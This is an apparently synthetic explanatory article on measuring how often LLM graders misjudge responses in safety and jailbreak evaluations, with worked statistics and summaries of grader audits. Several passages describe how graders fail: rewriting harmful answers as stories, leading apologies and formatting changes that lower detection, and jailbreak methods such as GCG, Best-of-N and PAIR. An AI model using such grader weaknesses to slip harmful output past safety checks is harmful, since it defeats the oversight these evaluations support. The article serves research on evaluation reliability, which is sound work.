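# Estimating how often language-model graders are wrong on safety evaluations when no answer key exists

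## What is a grading error, and why can it often not be checked?

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model, called the target model, gives harmful responses to a set of prompts. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models and to test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. One evaluation can produce tens of thousands of responses, so a second model, called the grader, usually reads each one and gives a verdict, in the simplest case "harmful" or "safe". Graders make mistakes, and these carry over into the published figure. The mistakes would be easy to count with an answer key, meaning a correct label for every response, but usually nobody has one. The problem is then to estimate the grader's error rate without an answer key.

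### From a prompt to a published rate

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe one such evaluation in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They chose 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime and defamation, and sent them to eight target models, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. A group of LLM graders checked each response for a refusal, decoded anything in cipher, and scored the response against a rubric, the written rule for what counts as harmful. The rubric has two scales from 0 to 2, one for whether the response treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives material help in carrying it out. A fixed rule turns the scores into a verdict, and for most hazards a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. The share of responses with a harmful verdict is the flagged rate, which jailbreak studies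 report as the attack success rate. Here it was 11.08% for the plain prompts and 18.65% for the disguised ones.

Developers produce their own figures in much the same way. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) that LLM-based grading models check whether each response was "not_unsafe" under its policies. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, across sixteen policy areas and seven languages, so 5.33% of responses were flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in older cards.

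Even after grading, the choice of cutoff for counting a response as harmful can change the result. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight graders over the same responses. One grader rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful flagged 4.6% of the target models' responses, while counting only 5s, as some published work does, flagged 1.3% of the same responses.

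### Misses and wrong flags

We assume for now that every response has a correct label, the one that a sound and fully informed assessment would give it, and we call this label the ground truth. A verdict can then be wrong in two ways.

| | Grader flags the response | Grader passes the response |
|---|---|---|
| Response is harmful | Correct flag | Miss (false negative) |
| Response is safe | Wrong flag (false positive) | Correct pass |

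Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it passes. The false negative rate is one minus sensitivity, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, so it is calculated from a column of the table rather than a row. The harm rate, written θ, is the share of all responses that are truly harmful. Most readers of a safety evaluation want the harm rate, but they get the flagged rate, written p, which is the share of all responses that the grader flags.

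*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, includes a completed version of the table. Annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. By their labels, the grader correctly flagged 183 responses, missed 3 it should have flagged, wrongly flagged 43 and correctly passed 271. Its sensitivity was 183/186 (98.4%), its specificity 271/314 (86.3%) and its precision 183/226 (81.0%).

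Published error rates do not always use these denominators. *SARSteer* gives its false negative rate as 3 out of 500, a share of all responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) also divides by all responses, reporting 26 misses among 270 as a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, beside a "false positive rate" of 3.7%. With the proper denominators, both rates are about 13%. The published figures make the grader look far more prone to miss harm than to over-flag because most of the 270 responses were harmful, as one can calculate from the stated precision of 94.4%.

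Precision is also easy to mistake for sensitivity because it is much easier to measure, since one only has to read the responses the grader flagged. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), annotators read 76 flagged and 76 passed responses. They disagreed with 1.67% of the passes and relabelled 11.33% of the flagged responses as safe, so precision was about 89%. Sensitivity also depends on what share of all responses in the evaluation the grader flagged. If it flagged half of them, sensitivity is about 98%. If it flagged one in twenty, sensitivity is about 74%, because a small share of a much larger number of passes adds up to many misses.

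The flagged rate follows from these quantities by simple bookkeeping. Harmful responses are a share θ of the total, and the grader flags a fraction Se (sensitivity) of them. Safe responses are the remaining 1 − θ, and the grader wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of them, where Sp is specificity. Adding the two streams of flags gives

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity for graders that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and show when the raw rate is too high or too low. Applied to harm, their result is that p is too high when θ is below (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)] and too low when θ is above it. With a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%, this threshold is a harm rate of 75%, so the grader would overstate harm in almost any safety evaluation. The identity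 also implies that p can rise while θ stays the same, if specificity falls. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that a reported increase in attack success may come from an attack that only causes more false positives.

Now take an evaluation with 1,000 responses and 88 flags. Here are two states of affairs that would both produce it.

| | 100 responses are harmful | 50 responses are harmful |
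|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 70 | 45 |
| Misses | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong flags | 18 | 43 |
| Correct passes | 882 | 907 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98% | 95.5% |
| Precision | 79.5% | 51.1% |
| Flagged rate | 8.8% | 8.8% |

The published rate would be 8.8% in both cases, and the 88 flags are not enough to tell whether it understates a true harm rate of 10% or overstates one of 5%. Grading a million more responses would estimate p more precisely but would not resolve the ambiguity, because the identity is one equation with three unknowns. The result does not rule out any harm rate, because a grader that flagged 8.8% of responses at random would produce it whatever the target model did.

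Two graders can flag nearly the same share of responses but differ widely in how many harmful ones they catch. In the study by Wan and colleagues, one author labelled 1,040 responses by hand and found 48 harmful. The classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 65 of the 1,040 and OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 58, a difference of less than one percentage point. Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of the 48 harmful responses, and the Moderation tool caught 13.

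### Why the answer key is missing

The most obvious reason is that there are too many responses for people to check. In the MLCommons benchmark, the analysis covered 264 prompts, eleven jailbreak techniques and eight models, for a total of about 23,000 responses. At a minute each, one reader would need more than nine working weeks, and would have to start again with the next model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Each requires assessing a whole sequence of actions, for which a minute would not be enough.

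Judging many responses also takes the right training. While labelling, Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Biology is even harder to judge. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model almost never fabricates citations but occasionally misrepresents earlier findings, an error that takes familiarity with the field to catch. A label from someone without that familiarity is another verdict whose error rate is unknown.

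Whether a grade is wrong also depends on what the rubric was meant to cover. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. In their experiment, one target model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Anthropic describes a more serious case, in which its model declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. The grading, which the company calls "deliberately conservative", flagged many responses of this kind for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Under a rubric about net harm to the user, some of those flags would be mistakes.

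In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating is reasonable. They describe three sources of variation in human ratings. Raters may be inattentive, they may read the instructions differently, or they may find both "yes" and "no" defensible but have to pick one because the form allows only one answer. A grader may choose the other answer in the same situation. Only the lapses of inattentive raters are errors in the ordinary sense, but all three sources affect the human labels.

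More precise definitions help somewhat. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that three LLMs reading the same detailed definition were unanimous more often than three human annotators on conversations from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. This was partly because the annotators filed a conversation under one category when several applied. LLMs can also agree on a wrong label.

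Even where people can label responses, labelling is inefficient when harm is rare. *AILuminate* (2025) notes that most models tested on its safety benchmark have had safety training and seldom respond unsafely, so the benchmark's designers tune the graders above all to avoid passing a harmful response. Checking whether they succeeded requires searching the passed responses for misses, which are harmful responses that the grader passed. In the worked example with 50 harmful responses, there are 5 misses among 912 passes, so a person would read about 180 passed responses for each miss found. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 labelled responses contains about one harmful response, which is too few to estimate sensitivity.

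Finally, some responses are too hard for human annotators to label correctly. Jailbreaks often have the target model answer in base64, in a cipher, in another language, or inside a story or a block of code. The MLCommons standard calls for a reasonable effort to decode such text and to score what a user could extract from it. An annotator who fails to decode a dangerous response will label it safe, and a grader that decodes it correctly will then appear to be wrong. The problem probably gets worse as target models improve, because fewer people can tell whether a technical plan is sound.

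### Random and systematic error

An LLM grader usually generates its verdict with some randomness, so the same response can get a different verdict on a second call. This variation is called random error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured it by having two small OpenAI models score responses to 29 questions, 50 times each. Grader noise accounted for 44.7% of the variance in the scores. That figure should not be applied to safety verdicts, because it comes from quality scores by older models. But the method needs no human labels and works for any grader.

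Systematic error recurs each time a grader scores the same response, so asking it again does not help. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 34 responses from Llama-3 that humans had labeled safe. A simple check for refusal phrases classified 32 of them as refusals, mostly to requests about bombs or weapons. The tool scores the response without the request, and it flags refusals that mention bombs. *SARSteer* gives a similar explanation for its grader's 43 wrong flags, which is that the grader weighted the topic of a response over its content.

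Two graders can both have a sensitivity of 80% but make different kinds of error. One has an 80% chance of flagging any harmful response on any call. The other always flags the same four fifths of harmful responses and never flags the rest. Taking the majority verdict from five calls per response raises the first grader's sensitivity to 94% but leaves the second's at 80%. Repetition removes most of the random error but none of the systematic error. It also doesn't reveal the systematic error, because the second grader gives the same verdict every time.

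In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found this pattern in essay marking. Up to twelve LLMs scored each of 2,377 student essays at least three times. A grader's scores were acceptably repeatable with only one or two calls per essay. But graders that correlated about equally well with human marks differed in severity by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Averaging repeated calls did not make them more accurate, because it reduces random variation but not bias.

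*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that when a grader repeats an error on the same response, a reliability coefficient cannot separate that error from real differences between responses. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) accordingly first requires a grader to be consistent, which can be tested without human labels, and then separately examines how far it departs from human judgement.

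### What one may want to know

Someone who asks how good a grader is may want to know which verdicts are wrong, how often the grader errs in each direction, or what the true harm rate is. Anyone who acts on individual verdicts, for instance by blocking responses, needs to know which ones are wrong, while a published safety figure requires only the harm rate. Guerdan and colleagues make a similar distinction between content filtering and prevalence estimation. For filtering, they measure how often the grader and the human raters make the same decision on an item. For prevalence, they measure the difference between the grader's overall rate and the raters' overall rate.

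A grader can estimate the harm rate accurately and still misjudge many of the harmful responses. The 1-to-5 grader of Wan and colleagues, with its cutoff at 3, flagged 4.6% of responses, the same share that the human labels marked as harmful. Yet its chance-corrected agreement with those labels was only 0.65, which works out to 16 misses and 16 wrong flags. These errors cancelled out in the harm rate, but a filter built on the same verdicts would have let through a third of the harmful responses.

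This is why a full answer key is not always necessary. If people label a few hundred responses chosen at random, they can estimate the grader's error rates without learning which of the remaining verdicts are wrong. The same labels also give a rough harm rate without using the grader, and once the error rates are known, one can solve the identity for θ. It is harder to work out the error rates from the harm rate. Suppose the harm rate is known to be 5% and the flagged rate is 8.8%. The grader might catch every harmful response and wrongly flag 4% of the safe ones, or it might catch none and wrongly flag 9.3%.

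The most direct substitute for an answer key is a calibration sample, a set of responses that have both a human label and a grader's verdict. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine a small calibration sample with a much larger set of responses that have only verdicts, and restrict the grader's error rates to a plausible range. They also warn that graders are rarely equally reliable on all responses, so a single pair of error rates may hide differences between easy and hard cases. When human labels are even scarcer, researchers may have verdicts from several graders on the same responses, or pairs of responses that differ only in wording and so should get the same verdict. They can also plant responses that they wrote to be harmful or safe, so that they already know the correct labels.

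For a few harms, an observable outcome determines the correct label. In one test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, Anthropic counts a success only if the model retrieves a secret string that it could not otherwise read. A program can verify the retrieval, but a grader still has to decide whether the model used the intended flaw.

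## How often are graders wrong where people have checked them?

In studies that compare safety graders with human labels, false negative rates range from 2% to 94%. Some graders are much better than others, but a good deal of the spread comes from which responses people labelled, so the same grader can have a low false negative rate on one calibration sample and a high one on another.

### Four graders on one set of responses

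In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four graders on 596 responses to HarmBench requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct, which makes 270 responses harmful. One grader is a classifier that HarmBench's developers trained for this job. The other three are small general-purpose LLMs, which Gao gave a short prompt asking whether the response complied with the harmful request.

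| Grader | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16.0% | 83.5% | 90.1% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 12.6% | 81.0% | 77.2% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 94.0% | 62.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 88.9% | 57.1% | 3.0% |

Gao reports sensitivity, precision and accuracy, and the other two columns are calculated from these. The harm rate was 45.3% according to the human labels. For the same responses, a researcher would have reported 3.0% using the smallest Qwen model as the grader, or 52.9% using the classifier.

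Accuracy hides most of this. Qwen2.5-3B found 16 of the 270 harmful responses and still agreed with the human label 57.1% of the time, when a grader that answered "safe" to everything would have scored 54.7%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, object to raw agreement on these grounds. They tested 21 graders on general benchmarks, not safety ones, and argue that exact-match agreement overstates how well a grader can tell good from bad because it takes no account of chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

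κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept its own rate of saying "harmful" but assigned the label at random. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Gao's figures give 0.80 for the classifier, 0.53 for Phi-3.5-mini, 0.18 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.06 for Qwen2.5-3B.

One simple way to correct a flagged rate is to multiply it by the grader's precision, as both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* do. This works well for the classifier, whose rate falls from 52.9% to 44.1%, close to the true 45.3%. For Qwen2.5-3B it increases the error, lowering the rate from 3.0% to 2.7%. The product is the share of all responses that are both flagged and harmful, so it leaves out harmful responses the grader missed and, if the precision figure is right, cannot exceed the true harm rate. Gao recommends that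 papers report the corrected rate beside the raw one, but notes that the correction does not help when a grader's main fault is low sensitivity.

Gao did not test larger graders or tune the prompts, so the wording may account for some of the low sensitivity. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's developers built this set of responses to validate it. The table is good evidence that the choice of grader can outweigh everything else in an evaluation. It is weak evidence that trained classifiers beat prompted LLMs in general, and it doesn't show how a frontier model would have done.

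### The same grader on different responses

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) also tested the HarmBench classifier, along with three other open graders, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. The test used 100 responses from JailbreakBench, another jailbreak benchmark. Three annotators judged 50 of them harmful and 50 safe by majority vote. WildGuard missed one of the harmful responses and ShieldGemma missed 25.

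Two of these graders also appear in other audits, so one can see how far their error rates travel.

| Grader | Audit | Responses labelled | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 596 | 2.6% | 16.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | Eiras and colleagues | 100 | 12% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Eiras and colleagues | 100 | 4% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Wan and colleagues | 1,040 | 6.3% | 2.0% |

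The smaller audit had only 50 harmful and 50 safe responses, so each response moves a rate by two percentage points, and some of these gaps are noise. The gap in Llama Guard 3's false positive rate is too big to be noise. At a rate of 2%, we would expect one wrong flag among 50 safe responses, and there were six. The safe responses in the larger audit were probably easier to recognise as safe, though the two audits may also have used different definitions of harm.

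A published error rate may not apply to a different set of responses. A grader's sensitivity and specificity are averages over the responses it was tested on, and they change with the mix of easy and hard cases. Eiras and colleagues add that three of their four graders were released after the JailbreakBench labels, so their developers may have trained them on the same or very similar data. If they did, the measured error rates are lower than they would be on new data.

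The style of a response alone can change a grader's error rates. Eiras and colleagues had another LLM rewrite the 100 responses as bullet points, as a news report and as a story, keeping the meaning. A person then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 99% to 100% of cases. On the stories, the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 12% to 36%, which is 12 more misses among the 50 harmful responses. ShieldGemma's rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer harmful response but wrongly flagged three more harmless ones. Bullet points made all four graders slightly more accurate.

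The HarmBench classifier flagged 55% of the original responses but only 39% of the same responses rewritten as stories, although half were harmful in both versions. A target model that answered in stories would therefore have looked 16 points safer in published results.

A grader can also agree with human labels for the wrong reason. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared 11 LLM graders with human safety judgements and tested how the graders responded to apologies and padding. An apology at the start of a response could shift a grader's preferences by up to 98%. Most safe responses in a labelled set may well be refusals that begin with "I am sorry". Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that such a set cannot distinguish a grader that recognises safety from one that recognises apologies. Both would agree with the annotators on that set, but the second would misgrade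 responses that refuse without apologising or that apologise and then comply.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND that makes such edits automatically. In preliminary tests of four graders on four benchmarks, covering safety, persuasion, misuse and agents, no grader was reliable throughout, and changes in formatting, phrasing or length were enough to cause failures. Text added to fool a grader can do more damage than these accidental changes.

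### Testing the "coin flip" result

The largest of the audits, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reaches the bleakest conclusion, which is that graders in jailbreak evaluations do on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Its researchers took 100 HarmBench requests and put them to four open target models, ranging from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Qwen3 with 32 billion. They used five kinds of attack:

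- direct prompting, which sends the request unaltered, many times over
- GCG, which appends a string of characters chosen by an optimiser
- GCG-REINFORCE, which does the same but lets a grader's scores steer the optimiser
- Best-of-N, which sends a great many randomly garbled copies of the request and keeps the most harmful-looking response
- PAIR, in which a second LLM keeps rewriting the prompt

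People then labelled 6,642 of the responses on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. Four graders scored the same responses: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

For the main comparison, the researchers cut the data down to 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and safe ones for each pairing of target model and attack, so a grader that guessed would score 50%. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% when the target was Llama 3.1 8B and 58% when it was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The 20 pairings average about 137 responses each, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight points. If these two pairings are of typical size, neither score is clearly different from chance. Over the whole balanced set, three of the graders scored 51%, 54% and 59%.

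Moving the cutoff does not help much. The paper checks this with the AUROC, the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The AUROC does not depend on any cutoff, and random guessing gives 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's responses, it ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG.

How the researchers chose responses to label helps explain why these numbers differ so much from Gao's 90.1% for the HarmBench classifier. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, nearly all of which fail, and paying people to read thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. The researchers therefore ran another grader, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, over all the attack outputs first, and gave people only the responses that it flagged.

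A grader's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which responses people check. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses, of which 500 are harmful. A grader correctly flags 450 of these and wrongly flags 450 of the 9,500 safe ones, so 95% of its verdicts are correct. If people check only the 900 responses it flagged, they will find that half are safe and measure its accuracy at 50%, even though its verdicts are the same.

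StrongREJECT was not among the four graders in the audit, so none of them had to score exactly 50%. But graders tend to misjudge the same responses, and the more a grader's wrong flags overlap with StrongREJECT's, the closer it will come to 50% on this sample. The accuracies therefore measure how well a second grader can separate StrongREJECT's correct flags from its wrong ones. A grader's accuracy on all the responses in an evaluation would almost certainly be higher, because those include the easy refusals.

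The selection also hides errors. In the made-up case, the grader's 50 misses are among 9,100 responses that nobody labelled. In the real audit, the sample excludes harmful responses that StrongREJECT passed as safe, so nobody can say how many there were or whether the other four graders would have caught them. The audit can measure wrong flags fairly well, but it can find misses only among harmful responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged.

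The paper's counts also disagree with its percentages. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 21.6%. Either the counts or the percentages were swapped, and whether StrongREJECT's flags were mostly right or mostly wrong depends on which. The paper also says that the number of responses falls steadily from score 1 to score 5. If that is true, the top three scores can hold at most three fifths of the sample, so 78% cannot be harmful. The counts therefore look right and the percentages swapped, which would mean that, by these labels, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in the sample were wrong.

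That finding is serious despite the problem with the headline. It matters most for attacks that make many attempts, because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of its responses. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand. Over 10,000 attempts at one request, it will wrongly flag about ten responses, and the attack will almost certainly count as a success even if the target model refused every time. In one comparison in the paper, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied the rates by precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

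The audit also tested whether agreement among graders is a sign that they are right. For each response, the researchers computed a concordance score, which is 1 if all the graders give the same verdict and 0 if they split evenly, and then averaged it for each of the 100 requests. On several requests the graders were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. When the other three graders were all wrong about a response, one grader's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, another's from 59% to 30% and a third's from 51% to 23%. Some of that fall may only mean that all four are biased towards the same verdict, and the sample includes thousands of responses that had already fooled a fifth grading model. Even so, adding another grader was little help on the responses that the others had misjudged.

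The paper offers a subset of 41 requests that are easier to grade, on which the graders' average accuracy reaches 70%. The researchers used the same labels to pick these requests and to measure accuracy on them, so part of the gain is probably luck. A benchmark made of easy-to-grade requests will also provide little information about harms that are harder to grade.

### Can human labels serve as the ground truth?

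All of these audits count a grader as wrong when it disagrees with people. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired annotators, who first took a ten-example quiz, to label the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' labels, they agreed on whether the response was harmful in 95% of cases. Label errors at that rate cannot explain grader accuracies in the fifties, because a perfect grader would have scored about 95%.

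The same 5% error rate would badly distort a grader's measured sensitivity where harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 responses are harmful, and annotators mislabel 5% of the harmful responses and 5% of the safe ones. They would label 190 responses as harmful, of which 95 are harmful and 95 are safe. A perfect grader would flag only the 95 harmful ones among those 190, so its sensitivity measured against the human labels would appear to be 50%.

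Taking the majority label of three annotators, as HarmBench and JailbreakBench do, helps if their mistakes are independent. If each annotator is wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time, and the perfect grader's apparent sensitivity rises to 88%. A majority vote doesn't help when all three misread a response in the same way.

A grader's measured error rate also depends on what the annotators were asked. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they judged whether the target model complied, not whether its answer would work. Malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful, and so could a partial answer full of caveats. Someone who cares about real-world danger might want a grader that labels broken code as harmless, but this audit would count that label as an error. Agreement among annotators doesn't rule out this mismatch, because they can all apply the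 same instructions faithfully.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that when more than one label is defensible, the design of the annotation form can determine which grader looks best. Suppose 100 people must each pick one label for a response, and 70 choose "safe" and 30 choose "harmful". All 70 might consider "safe" the only defensible answer, in which case 30 people find "harmful" defensible. Or 40 of the 70 might have accepted either label, in which case 70 people find "harmful" defensible. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of forced choices can distinguish these cases unless the form includes instructions for when both answers are reasonable.

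A grader that breaks such ties differently from the annotators will appear to make errors even if it judges each response as they do. A grader can also match the forced choices well and still predict poorly what people find acceptable.

To see how much this affects the choice of a grader, Guerdan and colleagues ran eight commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks and asked them both for a single answer and for every answer that could reasonably apply. The task closest to safety grading was judging whether online comments are toxic. On that task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with forced choices, but Mistral Small, which ranked seventh by that measure, was first by agreement with the fuller ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions to allow or block a comment were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's. In the conference version of the paper, which includes a ninth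 LLM, the largest loss from choosing the wrong grader was 31%.

The human side of this comparison is partly simulated. The existing datasets held only forced choices from people, so the researchers assumed a rate at which someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of rates taken from the LLMs' behaviour. When the assumed rate was below about 20% to 30%, the best measure based on forced choices lost little. Simple agreement, which most safety audits report, did worse even at low rates. The experiment therefore shows that relying on forced choices can lead to selecting the wrong grader, but not how often this happens with real annotators.

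Fixing this takes fairly little work. A form can include a "maybe" option, with clear instructions to use it when both answers are defensible, or let annotators tick every answer that applies. For data already labelled, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of rating on about 100 items was almost as good as having them for the whole set. Users of the evaluation can then decide how to treat the disputed cases. A company filtering content for children might count them all as harmful, and a researcher comparing jailbreaks might report the harm rate with and without them.

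### What developers disclose about their graders

None of the three main audits tested a frontier model as a grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because submitting harmful text to them for judgement often led to suspended accounts. Today's large models may well follow a rubric better than the small ones in these audits, so we can't assume the audits' error rates apply to the graders behind current system cards. Those graders need their own error rates, which the developers are in the best position to supply.

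Developers who release graders publish some validation, but the amount varies. Eiras and colleagues note that HarmBench's developers checked their classifier on about 600 human-labelled responses and lightly tested its robustness. Meta tested Llama Guard 3 on examples from a standard list of hazards but didn't say how many.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card reports no false positive or false negative rate for the graders in its sections on disallowed content and jailbreaks. It does give 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Such intervals normally reflect the limited number of prompts, and a systematic grading error would not widen them.

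OpenAI also tests the model against attackers who adapt over several turns. Each attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and a single unsafe answer counts as a failure for the model. This is a sensible way to measure the worst case, but wrong flags accumulate just as they do in Best-of-N. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, independently each time, a model that never gave harmful help would pass a test of 100 attempts only 37% of the time. Missed unsafe answers have the opposite effect, making the model look safer than it is, and a reader cannot tell which effect is larger without knowing both error rates.

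Graders' error rates matter most when the reported harm is rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate the company's harassment policy, based on the kinds of conversation people had with an earlier model. That leaves 466 violations per million outputs. If this is the share of outputs that a grader flagged, uncorrected for its errors, the grader's false positive rate cannot be much above 0.047%, because the total includes wrong flags. The lowest false positive rate in Gao's table is 0.6%, about 13 times as high. A rate below 0.047% is still possible, because ordinary conversations are much easier to grade than jailbreaks. The estimate doesn't limit the miss rate in the same way. If all the flags were right but the grader caught only half of the harassment, the true rate would be twice the published one.

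## How much can a small labelled sample tell?

A few hundred human labels are enough to correct the share of responses a grader flags for the grader's errors. When harm is rare, though, the corrected rate is often less certain than an estimate from the labels alone. Better formulas reduce this uncertainty, but choosing carefully which responses people label reduces it more.

### Solving for the harm rate

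Anyone who knows a grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can solve the identity from the first section for the harm rate:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator is the flagged rate minus the share that the grader would flag if every response were safe. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the rate at which the grader flags harmful responses minus the rate at which it flags safe ones.

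Suppose a grader flags 8% of responses and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The harm rate is then 0.03/0.75, or 4%, half the flagged rate. If the specificity is 97% instead, the estimate rises by more than half, to 0.05/0.77, or 6.5%. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 80% to 70% only moves the estimate from 4% to 4.6%. At a harm rate of 4% there are 24 safe responses for every harmful one, so a small change in the false positive rate adds or removes many flags.

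The formula can also give impossible answers. With a specificity of 91%, the same 8% flagged rate gives a harm rate of −1.4%, because the grader should have flagged 9% even if every response were safe. A negative estimate means that at least one input is inaccurate. Perhaps the labelled sample was unrepresentative by chance, or its safe responses were harder to grade than those in the evaluation. Lee and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, which is reasonable as arithmetic but can make a failed calibration look like a finding of no harm.

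The correction becomes unusable as J approaches zero, where the grader flags harmful and safe responses equally often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which Mistral Large marked answers to biology exam questions from a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. Mistral Large's J was estimated at 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. The interval also includes zero, where the formula is undefined.

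### Why specificity dominates the uncertainty

Nobody knows the error rates exactly. Suppose people have labelled 200 responses as safe and the grader flagged 10 of them. The estimated specificity is 95%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 98%. With a flagged rate of 8% and a sensitivity of 80%, the low end of that interval gives a harm rate of zero and the high end gives 7.7%. People would have to label about 3,000 safe responses to estimate the harm rate to within one percentage point.

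Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With n graded responses, m₀ labelled safe responses and m₁ labelled harmful ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J².

The three terms come from the flagged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. In the example, with 50 labelled harmful responses and a very large evaluation, the specificity term makes up about 98% of the total. Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to the labelled counts for each error rate before calculating the interval. This prevents a small sample with no errors from making the grader look perfect.

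They tested the interval in a simulation where the grader had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, with 1,000 graded responses and 200 labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw flagged rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

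Labels for safe and harmful responses are not equally useful, so Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide them. When both error rates are small, the interval is shortest with roughly

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

In the example, the rule gives 5.75 safe responses per harmful one. It uses the flagged rate in place of the unknown harm rate, and here the flagged rate is twice as high. With the true harm rate of 4%, the ratio would be 12. They suggest first labelling a pilot of about ten responses of each kind to estimate the error rates. That is too few for a grader this specific, because with a false positive rate of 5%, ten safe responses will contain no wrong flags 60% of the time.

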